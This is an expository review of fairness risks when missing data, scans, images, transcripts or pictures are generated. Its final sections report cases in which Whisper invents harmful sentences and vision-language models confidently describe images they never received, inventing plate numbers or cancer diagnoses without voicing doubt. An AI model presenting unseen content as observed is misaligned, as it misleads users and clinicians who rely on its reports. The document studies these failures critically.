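Jeong and colleagues prove that no single reconstruction method is safe to use with every downstream model. They call a filling method "conformal" for a family of models if at least one model in the family, working on the filled-in data, has a group gap below ε and an average error of at most δ. For any ε and δ below 0.5, there is a dataset and a pair of model families for which no filling method is conformal for both. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error of 0.5, so even a very weak requirement can be impossible to meet.

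The earlier smudge example isn't part of the proof, but it shows how such a conflict can arise. The uniform grey of the posterior mean suits a program that averages brightness over many patients, but not one that looks for individual bright spots. If one group lacks the scan more often, the second program will miss more of that group's spots.

The theorem shows that such a dataset exists, not that the conflict is common. Experiments in the same paper suggest that the choice of filling method matters in practice. Jeong and colleagues paired existing methods for training fair models with two simple ways to fill in missing values, the mean and the average of the most similar cases. On records of US criminal defendants, one fairness method did much better with the mean. On census data, the same method did slightly better with similar cases, while another did clearly better with the mean. The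 researchers had deleted values from both datasets at rates chosen to produce a disparity, so these results don't show how large the effect is in ordinary data.

### Filling in by group can backfire

In the blood-test table, filling in the mean of the patient's own group reduces both errors to 4 and closes the gap. Jeong and colleagues suggest doing this when group means differ a lot, if it is legal and ethical. This method works only if the missing values in each group resemble the recorded ones.

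Jeanselme and colleagues show what happens when they do not. Filling in any constant c gives a group a squared error of (u − c)² plus the variance of its missing values, where u is their mean. The group's own recorded mean is therefore worse than the whole population's whenever it is further from u. How far u lies from the recorded mean depends on how selectively doctors recorded the values:

u − (recorded mean of the group) = −ρσ / √(α(1 − α))

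where ρ is the correlation between a value and whether doctors recorded it, σ is the group's standard deviation and α is the proportion recorded.

Suppose doctors ordered the blood test mainly for minority patients whose results they expected to be high. The 100 recorded minority values still average 14, but the 150 missing ones average 11, with a variance of 4. Filling in the group's recorded mean of 14 now gives an error of 13, while filling in the population's recorded mean of 10.4 gives 4.36. The population mean is better whenever the missing values average less than 12.2, the midpoint between 10.4 and 14.

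The recorded values could be identical in both versions of the example, so nobody can tell from them alone whether filling in missing values by group will help or hurt the minority. That depends on why the other 150 patients were not tested.

Jeanselme and colleagues also simulated 100,000 majority patients and 1,000 members of a disadvantaged group in which the disease presents differently. When values were missing because of limited access to care, a model that predicted disease had an AUC of 0.679 for the smaller group if the population mean filled the gaps and 0.872 if the group mean did. When values were missing because of guidelines, the population mean gave the higher AUC for that group, 0.785 compared with 0.753. The AUC over all patients stayed between 0.993 and 0.995, so a developer who checked only the overall score would have seen almost no difference.

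For confirmation bias, they report that the small group's reconstruction error rose from 0.020 with the population mean to 0.370 with the group mean. The 0.020 is hard to reconcile with their description of the simulation, where the missing values all exceed 0.5 and the population mean is close to 0. The squared error should therefore be at least about 0.25. The argument about means doesn't depend on this figure.

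Their test on real data used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. It covered 36,296 adults and the results of 67 laboratory tests from their first day. Patients who later died averaged 7.6 test orders that day, compared with 5.7 for survivors, which fits the idea that doctors watch sicker patients more closely. Female, Black and publicly insured patients had fewer orders.

The researchers filled in the missing results, trained a model to predict which patients would die within a week, and supposed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The table shows what proportion of the patients who died in each group were outside that 30%.

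| Patients | Population mean filled in | Own group's mean filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Not Black | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| Women | 34.8% | 33.0% |
| Men | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| Publicly insured | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Privately insured | 43.7% | 59.6% |

Filling in missing values with race-specific means instead of the population mean turned a lower miss rate for Black patients into a higher one. The model's overall AUC did not reveal this change, since it was 0.745 with the population mean and 0.744 with race-specific means. The AUC for Black patients alone also changed little, from 0.807 to 0.802. The race-specific means probably lowered many Black patients' predicted risks together, which would leave their order within the group almost unchanged but push some of them below the common cutoff.

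The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The reported standard deviations for Black patients, 7.4 and 8.2 points, are what one would expect if only about 36 Black patients in the test set had died. The change from 27.1% to 45.8% would then amount to about seven people. The change was also much smaller, from 31.4% to 33.6%, when the researchers added race to a more elaborate method, which predicts each missing value from the other tests and averages over ten versions.

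Filling in missing data by group also did not always hurt disadvantaged patients. Women and publicly insured patients did slightly better with it, while men and especially privately insured patients did worse. This suggests that filling in by group can help or harm either side, and that developers have to test the downstream task with and without it.

Discarding incomplete records doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Jeanselme and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which replacing missing values with the mean was fairer than discarding incomplete records. But in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), the option labelled LD (presumably listwise deletion, which discards those records) had the highest average fairness for every kind of missingness.

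### What carries over to learned generators

Both sets of theorems and experiments concern simple methods for filling in tabular data. A model that generates scans produces millions of values at once and uses other scans of the same patient as input, so the numbers above can't be used to estimate its error. Part of the reasoning still applies to it.

Let y be the observed data given to the generator. Among patients with the same y, the blood-test example applies, with means m₀(y) and m₁(y) and variances V₀(y) and V₁(y) for the two groups. A regression network trained on complete cases estimates the observed mean at each y, which is the average of m₀(y) and m₁(y) weighted by each group's share of the complete cases with that y.

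The generator may still do much better than a single constant. If patients with the same T1 and T2 scans have the same average contrast scan in both groups, then m₀(y) and m₁(y) are equal. A shortage of minority patients in the training data then causes no gap of this kind, provided the network has enough examples to learn from. The gap also shrinks if the patient's group can be inferred from the observed scans, because the network can then learn a separate average for each group without being explicitly trained to. In practice, a network with few examples of a group will learn that group's average less well.

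The variance term is harder to remove. If the missing scan is less predictable for one group, an ideal generator will make larger errors for that group even with unlimited training data. Posterior sampling doubles the squared error, so it also doubles the resulting gap between groups.

Jeanselme and colleagues' warning about filling in missing values by group also applies to generators that receive demographic data as input. These data help when a group's complete cases resemble its incomplete ones. But if doctors' reasons for ordering a scan differ between groups, the data can make the generator more confident in an incorrect average for that group. Testing on held-out complete cases won't reveal this error, because those patients were also scanned.

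### Group gaps in synthetic PET scans

PASTA, a diffusion model that generates PET scans from MRI scans, is the clearest case of developers testing a wholly generated modality for demographic gaps. Li, Yakushev and colleagues trained it on paired scans from 999 people in an Alzheimer's research collection and tested it on 123 others (*Translating MRI to PET through Conditional Diffusion Models with Enhanced Pathology Awareness*, 2026).

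The table gives the average error as a percentage of the brightness range, with the standard deviation between patients. The paper does not report group sizes, so the sizes for diagnosis are estimates from the make-up of the whole collection, which the researchers balanced across the training and test sets. The sizes for sex are rough estimates from the averages.

| Group | Estimated number | Average error | Standard deviation |
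|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 | 3.52 | 0.57 |
| Women | 53 | 3.35 | 0.41 |
| Under 60 | unknown | 3.55 | 0.55 |
| 60 to 70 | unknown | 3.30 | 0.36 |
| 70 to 80 | unknown | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Over 80 | unknown | 3.66 | 0.67 |
| Healthy | 37 | 3.26 | 0.44 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 60 | 3.47 | 0.56 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 25 | 3.57 | 0.46 |

Li and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by age, sex or diagnosis and concluded that PASTA "performs equitably" across these groups. They used a correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces the risk of chance findings but also makes real differences harder to detect.

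They do not report the test's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, but the figures in the table allow a rough estimate. If the correction covered all ten possible pairs of groups, the test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference between the sexes as large as the observed 0.17. The true difference would have had to be about 0.32 for the test to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

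The difference of 0.31 between healthy people and Alzheimer's patients is more suggestive. With the estimated group sizes, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01 before the correction and 0.1 after multiplying by ten. With the correction, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The results still rule out a large gap between men and women, but the groups are too small to show that there is no gap. By the same rough calculation, the true difference is probably no more than about 0.34, a tenth of the average error.

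*MRI-to-PET synthesis via deep learning for amyloid-β quantification in Alzheimer's disease* found the same pattern by diagnosis in a generator of amyloid PET scans, which show deposits of the protein amyloid. On people outside the training data, the generator's mean absolute error was 0.033 for Alzheimer's patients and 0.027 for healthy people. Its PSNR was 34.5 dB for the Alzheimer's patients and 35.3 dB for the healthy people.

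Reconstruction error that grows with disease can produce a gap between demographic groups. If Alzheimer's is more common in one group, that group's average error will be higher even if the generator is equally accurate for people with the same condition in every group.

Average error over a whole scan is also a limited measure of harm. PASTA could have equal average errors for men and women and still hide signs of Alzheimer's more often in one sex, because these signs occupy a small part of the brain. Li and colleagues measured errors in the regions that Alzheimer's affects most and used the synthetic scans to diagnose the disease, but they did not break down either result by sex or age.

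### Earlier evidence from accelerated MRI

The study of group gaps in image reconstruction began with faster MRI scans. An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image, and it can finish sooner if it skips some of them and a network fills in the rest. The results are only indirect evidence about missing modalities, because the scanner still measures part of the target image.

Du, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, describe their work as the first fairness analysis of a network that reconstructs brain MRI scans. They simulated fast scans from complete ones and ran five rounds of tests, each on 30 people, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from three age groups. Reconstructions were better for women than for men and worsened with age. The average SSIM was 0.876 for adults under 40 and 0.867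 for those over 65, and the PSNR was 8.7 dB and 6.7 dB, respectively.

The difference in SSIM is tiny. Du and colleagues accept that it may not matter to a doctor but think it could add to errors in later processing. A 2 dB difference in PSNR would mean about 59% more squared error for the older group. However, the PSNR values are strangely low. The overall average of 7.7 dB normally means a typical error of about 41% of the brightness range, which doesn't fit an SSIM of 0.87. PSNR was probably calculated on an unusual scale, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

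To look for the cause, they then trained on equal numbers from each group and balanced every small batch of training images. Both steps slightly weakened the evidence for a sex gap, but the sex and age gaps remained statistically significant. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the age gap, because people over 65 had the worst results despite being the largest age group in the collection (178 of 416 people).

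Du and colleagues suspect that differences in anatomy explain the differences in error. Women in the dataset tended to have smaller heads, and young adults had the largest brains relative to head size. If older brains also vary more, because age and disease change them in different ways, this would be an example of the variance term in Jeong and colleagues' theorem. Du and colleagues did not test this, and they had no data on race.

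*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) puts more weight on the make-up of the training data. It names datasets that overrepresent some populations as a major source of bias, and recommends more diverse data and separate results for each group. Both views can be right, since balanced data can remove one cause of a gap and leave another. Gaps also occur with other types of scanner. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant differences in reconstruction quality between subgroups in ultrasound tomography, which builds a cross-sectional image from sound waves.

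### What happens without reconstruction

A generator's gap between groups means little unless we know how large the gap would be if nobody filled in the missing modality. Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, provide part of that comparison. They built a system that converts a patient's vital signs, medications, chest X-ray and other data into text and predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. A second version predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They then hid modalities at random during prediction and did not generate replacements.

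Accuracy and fairness both fell on the two datasets as more modalities disappeared, noticeably so even with one or two hidden. Sampath and colleagues measured fairness by comparing white with non-white patients, and women with men, on how often the model predicted admission and what share of the patients who needed it the model identified. They show these results only as graphs, so the size of the change is hard to judge. They also hid modalities at random, whereas real gaps are likely to be more common in some groups.

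Their results for single modalities suggest that which modalities remain matters. Using vital signs alone, the model identified 69.4% of the white patients who needed intensive care but only 56.5% of the non-white patients who did. The figures for women and men were almost the same (68.5% and 68.4%). On the hospital admission task, the racial difference with vital signs alone was only one percentage point (64.0% and 63.0%).

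A generator could narrow a gap like the one in intensive care if it recovered information that helps non-white patients more, or widen it if its reconstructions were better for white patients. The study did not compare hidden modalities with generated ones, so it can't show which would happen.

### Race and ethnicity

No published study appears to have compared results for generated replacements of a missing modality across racial or ethnic groups. The PASTA test did not include race, and the MRI studies described earlier in this section do not report results by race. *The Multimodal Paradox* includes race in its fairness results, but those results do not involve reconstructing the missing data.

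The closest test of differences by ethnicity is probably Ohayon and colleagues' study of restored face images. They used artificially edited faces partly because the standard datasets do not record ethnicity.

*FairGen* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates entirely new medical images, including pictures of skin disease, to train other programs. The variance in FID across demographic groups was 862 for a baseline model and 317 for FairGen, or standard deviations of about 29 and 18 points. Generators can therefore produce images of very different quality for different groups. But FID tends to be higher when there are fewer images to compare, so part of the variation may reflect group size. Even a model that generates convincing images of dark skin may reconstruct a particular patient's skin inaccurately.

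The missing test is difficult to carry out because test sets are small. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) points out that minority groups in the test sets for medical image classifiers are often so small that the uncertainty in their results is larger than the bias an audit is meant to find. The PASTA study's whole test set had 123 people, but researchers would need about 136 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between men and women in that study, in a single comparison with no correction. Each person would need both the real scan and the scans that the generator takes as input.

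## Missing text, images and sound supplied by general-purpose models

PASTA learned to generate PET scans by training on paired MRI and PET scans from nearly a thousand people. A developer who lacks such pairs can instead prompt existing general-purpose models without retraining them. One model describes the available input in words, a second generates several candidates from the description, and a third picks the candidate that best fits the input.

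In all the gap-filling experiments below, the generator received no part of the missing item. The figures on demographic skew come from a related task, generating images from scratch.

### One clip, three designs

In *How Far Are We from Generating Missing Modalities with Foundation Models?* (2025), Ke, Wang and colleagues compared three designs. One of their examples is an item whose picture might be missing, leaving the caption "a dog is playing in a park" and a recording of barking.

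- In direct generation, an image generator such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1-dev receives the caption and draws a dog in a park. The barking plays no part.
- In generation with a filter, the same generator draws several pictures from the caption, and another model picks one. The filter is either ImageBind, which scores how similar a picture is to the observed input, or Qwen2.5-Omni, a multimodal language model prompted to act as a judge.
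- In generation with a miner and a filter, a multimodal language model first looks for useful details in the observed input and writes a fuller description, such as "a dog barking in a park". The generator and filter then work as before. The miner is either Qwen2.5-Omni or GPT-4o (which handled only images and text in this study).

With two filters and two miners, there are seven possible set-ups. Ke and colleagues tried each with six generators, two each for images, text and sound, which makes 42 variants. They hid 30%, 50% or 70% of one modality in three collections of captioned clips and in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

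Both designs with a filter beat direct generation on all four datasets. The table shows results on the VGGSound clips with 70% missing. The text score is the match error rate, roughly the share of wrong words. Lower is better in every column.

| Miner and filter | Image FID, 5 candidates | Image FID, 25 candidates | Text error, 5 candidates | Text error, 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No miner, ImageBind | 167 | 97 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
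| No miner, Qwen judge | 150 | 79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Qwen miner, Qwen judge | 135 | 72 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o miner, Qwen judge | 119 | 62 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Generating more candidate pictures helped a lot, but 25 candidates took about 107 seconds per item instead of 23 seconds, and 15 did about as well as 25. More specific instructions also helped. With five candidates, telling GPT-4o to list the objects in the scene cut the FID from 119 to 97, and asking for their positions as well cut it to 89. Asking for colours instead of positions gave an FID of 99, no better than listing objects alone.

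Since FID compares whole sets of pictures, a lower score doesn't mean that the dog in any one picture is the right breed.

The captions also made the task easier than filling a real gap. COCO's captions average about 11 words, which Ke and colleagues considered too short, so they had GPT-4o write new, detailed ones from the photographs. When they hid a photograph, its caption still contained details GPT-4o had taken from the image. This may partly explain why a classifier trained on COCO with 70% of one modality generated did almost as well as one trained on complete data.

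### Why generated sound did worst

Every variant had a negative signal-to-noise ratio for sound, meaning the part of the generated waveform that differed from the real one had more energy than the part that matched. Ke and colleagues blame weaker sound generators, text-only prompts, and the nature of the sounds, such as car horns and background noise. A photograph of a dog in a park doesn't show whether the dog is barking, how often, or how far it is from the microphone.

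However, the measure exaggerates the problem because it compares two waveforms moment by moment. Even a real recording of the same dog would score badly if the bark came half a second late. The other measure of sound quality was designed for speech, but these datasets contain many other sounds.

In *Can Text-to-image Model Assist Multi-modal Learning for Visual Recognition*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed most of the soundtracks from the videos used to train an action-recognition classifier, then filled the gaps either with zeros or with sound from a pretrained generator. Zeros gave higher accuracy on three of four datasets, for example 87.0% against 79.9% on UCF101, so generated sound can be worse training data than silence. On the fourth dataset, ActivityNet, generated sound gave higher accuracy, 54.4% against 45.6%.

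### What the newer systems do about fabricated content

*Knowledge Bridger* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system by some of the same researchers. A multimodal language model lists the main objects in the available input, with their number and attributes, and links them in a graph of statements such as "dog, in, park". The system turns the graph into several descriptions and generates five candidates for the missing input. It then builds a graph for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well their graphs and overall content match the available input.

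Filling in the missing data improved classification on a collection of chest X-rays and reports in which 70% of cases were incomplete. A classifier trained on the completed data had an F1 score of 46.3, compared with 31.5 when the researchers discarded the missing data and 57.0 when nothing was missing.

Knowledge Bridger acknowledges that using a large multimodal model "inherently leads to hallucinations". It limits the number of objects the model may list, partly to reduce hallucinations, and suggests looking up outside facts as a future remedy. The paper shows examples of hallucinations but does not count how often they occur. It also reports a result it calls paradoxical. On COCO, as the share of incomplete cases rose from 30% to 70%, the F1 score rose slightly from 77.5 to 77.9, while the similarity between generated and real items fell from 40.4 to 38.2. This can happen because a classifier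 can learn to recognise "dog" from any convincing example, even one that does not closely match the missing original.

AFM2, the system that Ke and colleagues built after their comparison, adds a loop in which a verifier, again Qwen2.5-Omni, rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on its consistency with the observed input and its risk of hallucination. If no candidate reaches a threshold, the verifier revises the instructions and the generator runs again. With GPT-4o as the miner, AFM2 reached an FID of 97 on VGGSound, compared with 119 for the best earlier design and 117 for Knowledge Bridger. On COCO it improved on Knowledge Bridger by only about 6% (15.2 against 16.2), less than the minimum improvement of 14% stated in the paper's abstract.

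Removing AFM2's miner raised the FID by 71 points but lowered the classifier's F1 score by only 0.63, so classification accuracy is a poor measure of whether the pictures are right. The verifier's rating can detect a cat where the caption says "dog", but it will miss a dog of the wrong colour if the caption doesn't mention colour.

In *Generating-Filtering-Ranking*, Kuai, Zhang and colleagues name hallucination as one of two main problems with generated data. Their filter, presented at a conference in 2026, converts the caption and each candidate picture into graphs of objects and relations, and rejects any picture that lacks an object or relation in the caption. It allows extra objects, and even favours pictures with extras that no earlier candidate contained, because variety improves the chance of matching something in the lost picture. It therefore catches omissions much better than inventions.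 It also removes adjectives, so it can't check colour or age. In their ablation tests, the filter raised the F1 score by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

*OMG-Agent* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name with three components. A planner writes down what the missing modality should contain, a retriever finds similar real examples in a database, and a diffusion model generates the result from the description and the examples. Unlike Knowledge Bridger and AFM2, the system has to be trained. Dai, Wang and colleagues attribute hallucination to generators that rely too much on what they memorised in training, and they use the retrieved examples to anchor the output. They tested the system by predicting whether speakers in video clips expressed positive or negative sentiment, and their main results do not include a count of false details. False details would be difficult to count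 because the system works with numerical features that people cannot look at or listen to.

The sentiment results show a limit on planning and retrieval, which could not recover most of what a speaker had said from sound features alone. On the CMU-MOSI clips, OMG-Agent classified sentiment correctly 86.7% of the time when only the words were available and 64.4% when only the sound features were. The best competing method reached 62.7% with only the sound features.

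### What a description leaves out

The data processing inequality applies to descriptions too, so putting the input into words cannot add information about the missing item and may lose some. A richer description helps by keeping more of the input, or by putting the input's content into a form that the generator can use.

The loss matters most when a description of a person leaves out sex, age or skin colour. Image generators can't draw a person without these traits, so they fill them in from the prior. Suppose a set of recordings has equal numbers of male and female speakers, and each is described only as "a person is talking". A generator that draws a man 81% of the time will show 81% of the women as men and 19% of the men as women. This is representation error, as with blurred faces, but much of it is avoidable here because the speaker's sex is clear from most voices.

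The opposite instruction can also cause problems. Knowledge Bridger prompts the language model to name people as "man" or "woman" instead of "person". This preserves information if the input is a photograph or a voice. If the input is the caption "a person on a bicycle", the language model has to guess, and the guess is then passed to the image generator as fact. In an illustration by Kuai and colleagues, the system makes a similar guess when it turns the caption "a couple is standing together posing next to a table" into a graph with a man and a woman. A picture of two women would presumably fail the filter, although it fits the caption.

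### Which people image generators draw by default

Researchers have measured the defaults of several generators that developers have used to fill gaps. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that did not mention sex or race. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, did much the same for 151 occupations and five generators. The first two rows of the table come from Gupta and Brown, and the last row comes from Klassert and colleagues' English prompts.

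| Generator | Where it has filled gaps | Shown as male | Shown as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Feng and colleagues' method | 77% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Knowledge Bridger; Kuai and colleagues' system | 81% | 61% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Ke and colleagues' comparison | under half | 87% |

The two studies used different prompts and different software to classify the faces, so small differences between rows mean little. Gupta and Brown also ran Stable Diffusion XL at 512 by 512 pixels, below the resolution it was designed for, which may have affected its images.

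The sex ratio in the generated images differed from that of the workforce. Women make up 48% of US scientists but only 1% to 18% of the generated ones, depending on the model. They make up 92% of hair stylists but 31% of those generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Gupta and Brown call this difference bias amplification. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) instead uses that term for a shift away from the proportions in the training data. A developer filling in missing data needs to compare the generated people with the people in the incomplete dataset.

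Newer commercial models also have strong defaults for race and gender. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) made 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white. Gemini generated images of mostly women, while GPT Image generated images of mostly men.

The defaults depend on the scene and the language of the prompt as well as the model. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models on scenes such as fires, floods and car accidents. About 86% of the people shown in danger were male, 8% were old and 5% had dark skin. FLUX.1-dev had favoured women in the occupation pictures, but its score here implies that on average about 95% of the people in each role were of one sex. When Klassert and colleagues switched from English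 to German prompts, the share of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% to 97%. An audit of a generator on one kind of prompt therefore can't be used to predict whom it will draw when it fills gaps in another dataset.

Selecting the best candidate could make the skew worse. Knowledge Bridger uses CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, in its ranking. Balestrio cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan which found that CLIP applies the word "person" more readily to white and male faces. Suppose a generator draws a man 81% of the time and makes five candidates for "a person". If the ranking ignores sex, 81% of the chosen pictures will show a man. If it always prefers a man, nearly all of them will, because the chance of all five candidates showing women is 0.02%. A real ranking would be somewhere in between. None of the papers on these systems tested for this effect.

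### Skew in a dataset with filled gaps

No published study appears to have measured how these defaults change the make-up of a multimodal dataset, or a downstream model's accuracy for different groups, when generated images replace missing ones. The closest is Feng and colleagues' work on their method, GTI-MM.

GTI-MM fills in missing pictures only in training data. It generates them from each recording's label and does not try to recover the originals. For the label "drinking coffee", it uses prompts such as "A photo of a woman drinking coffee", in which the person can also be a man, a child, "a person" or a group. It generates 100 pictures per label and gives each recording one of them at random, so a recording of a man can receive a picture of a woman or a child.

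GTI-MM still works well for recognising actions. With 95% of the training pictures missing on UCF101, accuracy on complete test clips was 78.2% with GTI-MM and 53.6% when zeros replaced the missing pictures. A model trained on complete data reached 88.8%. On ActivityNet, accuracy was 58.0% with GTI-MM and 17.5% with zeros.

Feng and colleagues also tried generating only men or only women. Accuracy was lower than with the mixed list, which they took as a reason to study fairness in future work. They did not report accuracy separately for men and women in the test clips. The mixed list gives some control over sex and age but leaves skin colour entirely to Stable Diffusion 2.1.

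*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a concern that generated images reused for training will reinforce demographic imbalances over time. This concern could also apply to GTI-MM, which generates images to use as training data.

### Invented sentences in speech transcripts

Transcribing speech should be one of the easiest cases, because a clear recording nearly determines the words. But when a recording contains no words, any sentence the model writes comes from its prior.

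The best-known measurements concern Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% (about 50) were explicitly harmful, for instance describing violence or implying false authority.

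Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer silent pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. The extra silence is enough to explain the gap between speakers with and without aphasia, even if Whisper processes their recordings the same way in every other respect.

Some fabricated text shows what kind of data a model learned from. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. One transcript ended with a subtitle credit, which suggests that Whisper had learned from subtitled video. In another, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added the German for "My wife, whom I loved so much". Someone reading only the transcript could easily think the speaker was a man whose wife had died.

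Later versions of Whisper still have the problem. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), by Barański and colleagues, reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The output was often a subtitle phrase, a filler or a repeated acknowledgement. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), the same team listed the most common invented phrases so that software can find and delete them. The list can't be used to catch a sentence that is invented for one patient and fits the conversation.

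*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that times each word more accurately. Its developers ran it on the AphasiaBank recordings from Koenecke and colleagues' study and found no harmful fabrications, though it got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings. They remove such loops by deleting any word that the model times at less than 50 milliseconds. If the test included only recordings on which Whisper had failed, it shows that the new version avoids Whisper's errors but doesn't measure how often it makes new ones.

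All these tests concern Whisper and its descendants, so they can't be used to judge unrelated transcribers. Whisper has many descendants, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, which developers trained on transcripts Whisper produced. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that Whisper's faults can spread this way.

### Reports and labels generated from images

Knowledge Bridger and the system from Kuai and colleagues can each generate a missing radiology report from the X-ray. The generator might mention a real fracture less often for one group of patients than for another, or add a disease because it is common among people who look similar. Neither paper compares its results by sex, age or race, so the results don't show whether either error occurs.

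Tang and colleagues provide limited, indirect evidence about descriptions of people. They had three multimodal language models label what bystanders were doing in generated emergency scenes, combined the labels by majority vote, and compared them with human labels on 400 images. Agreement averaged 88%, with an average difference of 2.8 percentage points between male and female bystanders. The difference was 0.5 points for physical intervention, such as reaching out to help, and 9.2 points for posture. Choosing labels from fixed lists for synthetic people is easier than writing a report on a real patient. Tang and colleagues do not say for which sex the labels were less accurate.

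## Models that answer about images they were never given

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. When asked "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without being given the X-ray, such a model may describe a fracture anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this a mirage, which they define as a model describing visual features when it received no image, without expressing doubt or saying that it is making an assumption.

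A mirage differs from a false detail added to a real image. If a model receives an X-ray and reports a fracture that isn't there, a radiologist can find the error by looking at the X-ray, but with a mirage there is no image to check. A mirage can also be correct by chance, as when a model reports "no abnormality" for a healthy patient's missing X-ray. Mirages therefore only partly overlap with fabricated content, which must be false. Open guessing differs from a mirage because the reader learns that the answer is a guess made without an image and can weigh it accordingly.

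### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no pictures attached. The questions, called Phantom-0, cover 20 categories, from X-rays and retinal photographs to number plates, newspapers and circuit diagrams. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

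The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. When the researchers added an instruction common in model testing, to base all statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

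The researchers tested the models through their APIs. The companies' consumer chat apps flagged missing images more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this advantage. Software that passes images to a model may add such a line automatically, so the model could be least likely to flag a missing image when an upload has failed.

The scoring may overstate the rates somewhat, because an answer that treats the question as one of general knowledge, without describing any image, would also count as a mirage. The team tried to prevent this by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions. With only ten questions in each category, the test is too small to show which categories have the highest rates.

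### Invented scans that lean towards disease

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. The prompt said that one image was attached, but there was none. The supposed image was a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray or a pathology slide. The researchers ran each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

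"Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Many of the diseases need urgent treatment, including melanoma, other cancers and STEMI, a type of heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked. If a photograph of a harmless mole failed to upload, a model could still tell the user that the mole was melanoma.

The wording probably contributed to this bias, since people rarely ask for a "final diagnosis" of something healthy. The test also covered only one model. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray it was never given and reported no abnormalities.

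*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a similar default when only part of the image was missing. With the lesion covered in 200 skin images, Google's medical model MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases. Its default was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the image before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72% of the time.

### High test scores without images

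Ordinary test scores may not reveal any of this. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the visual material, and calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were 70–80%. Across the tests the scores ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical tests were near the top.

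Lucky guesses account for part of models' accuracy without images. The radiology test VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model's accuracy with images were 75%, random guessing would give a mirage score of 67%. Luck explains less on tests with four or five options, where GPT-5.1 still answered 44–48% of questions correctly without images.

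Asadi and colleagues also report that in every pairing of model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their own counts include an apparent exception. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions correctly without images (32%) and 69% with them, so images added 37 points. The figures may come from different runs.

Researchers trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

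This result reflects the design of the test more than the radiologists' skill. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn how to predict the answers from their wording, which the radiologists had no chance to do. A hospital that chooses a system by its ReXVQA score can't tell from the score whether the system reads X-rays.

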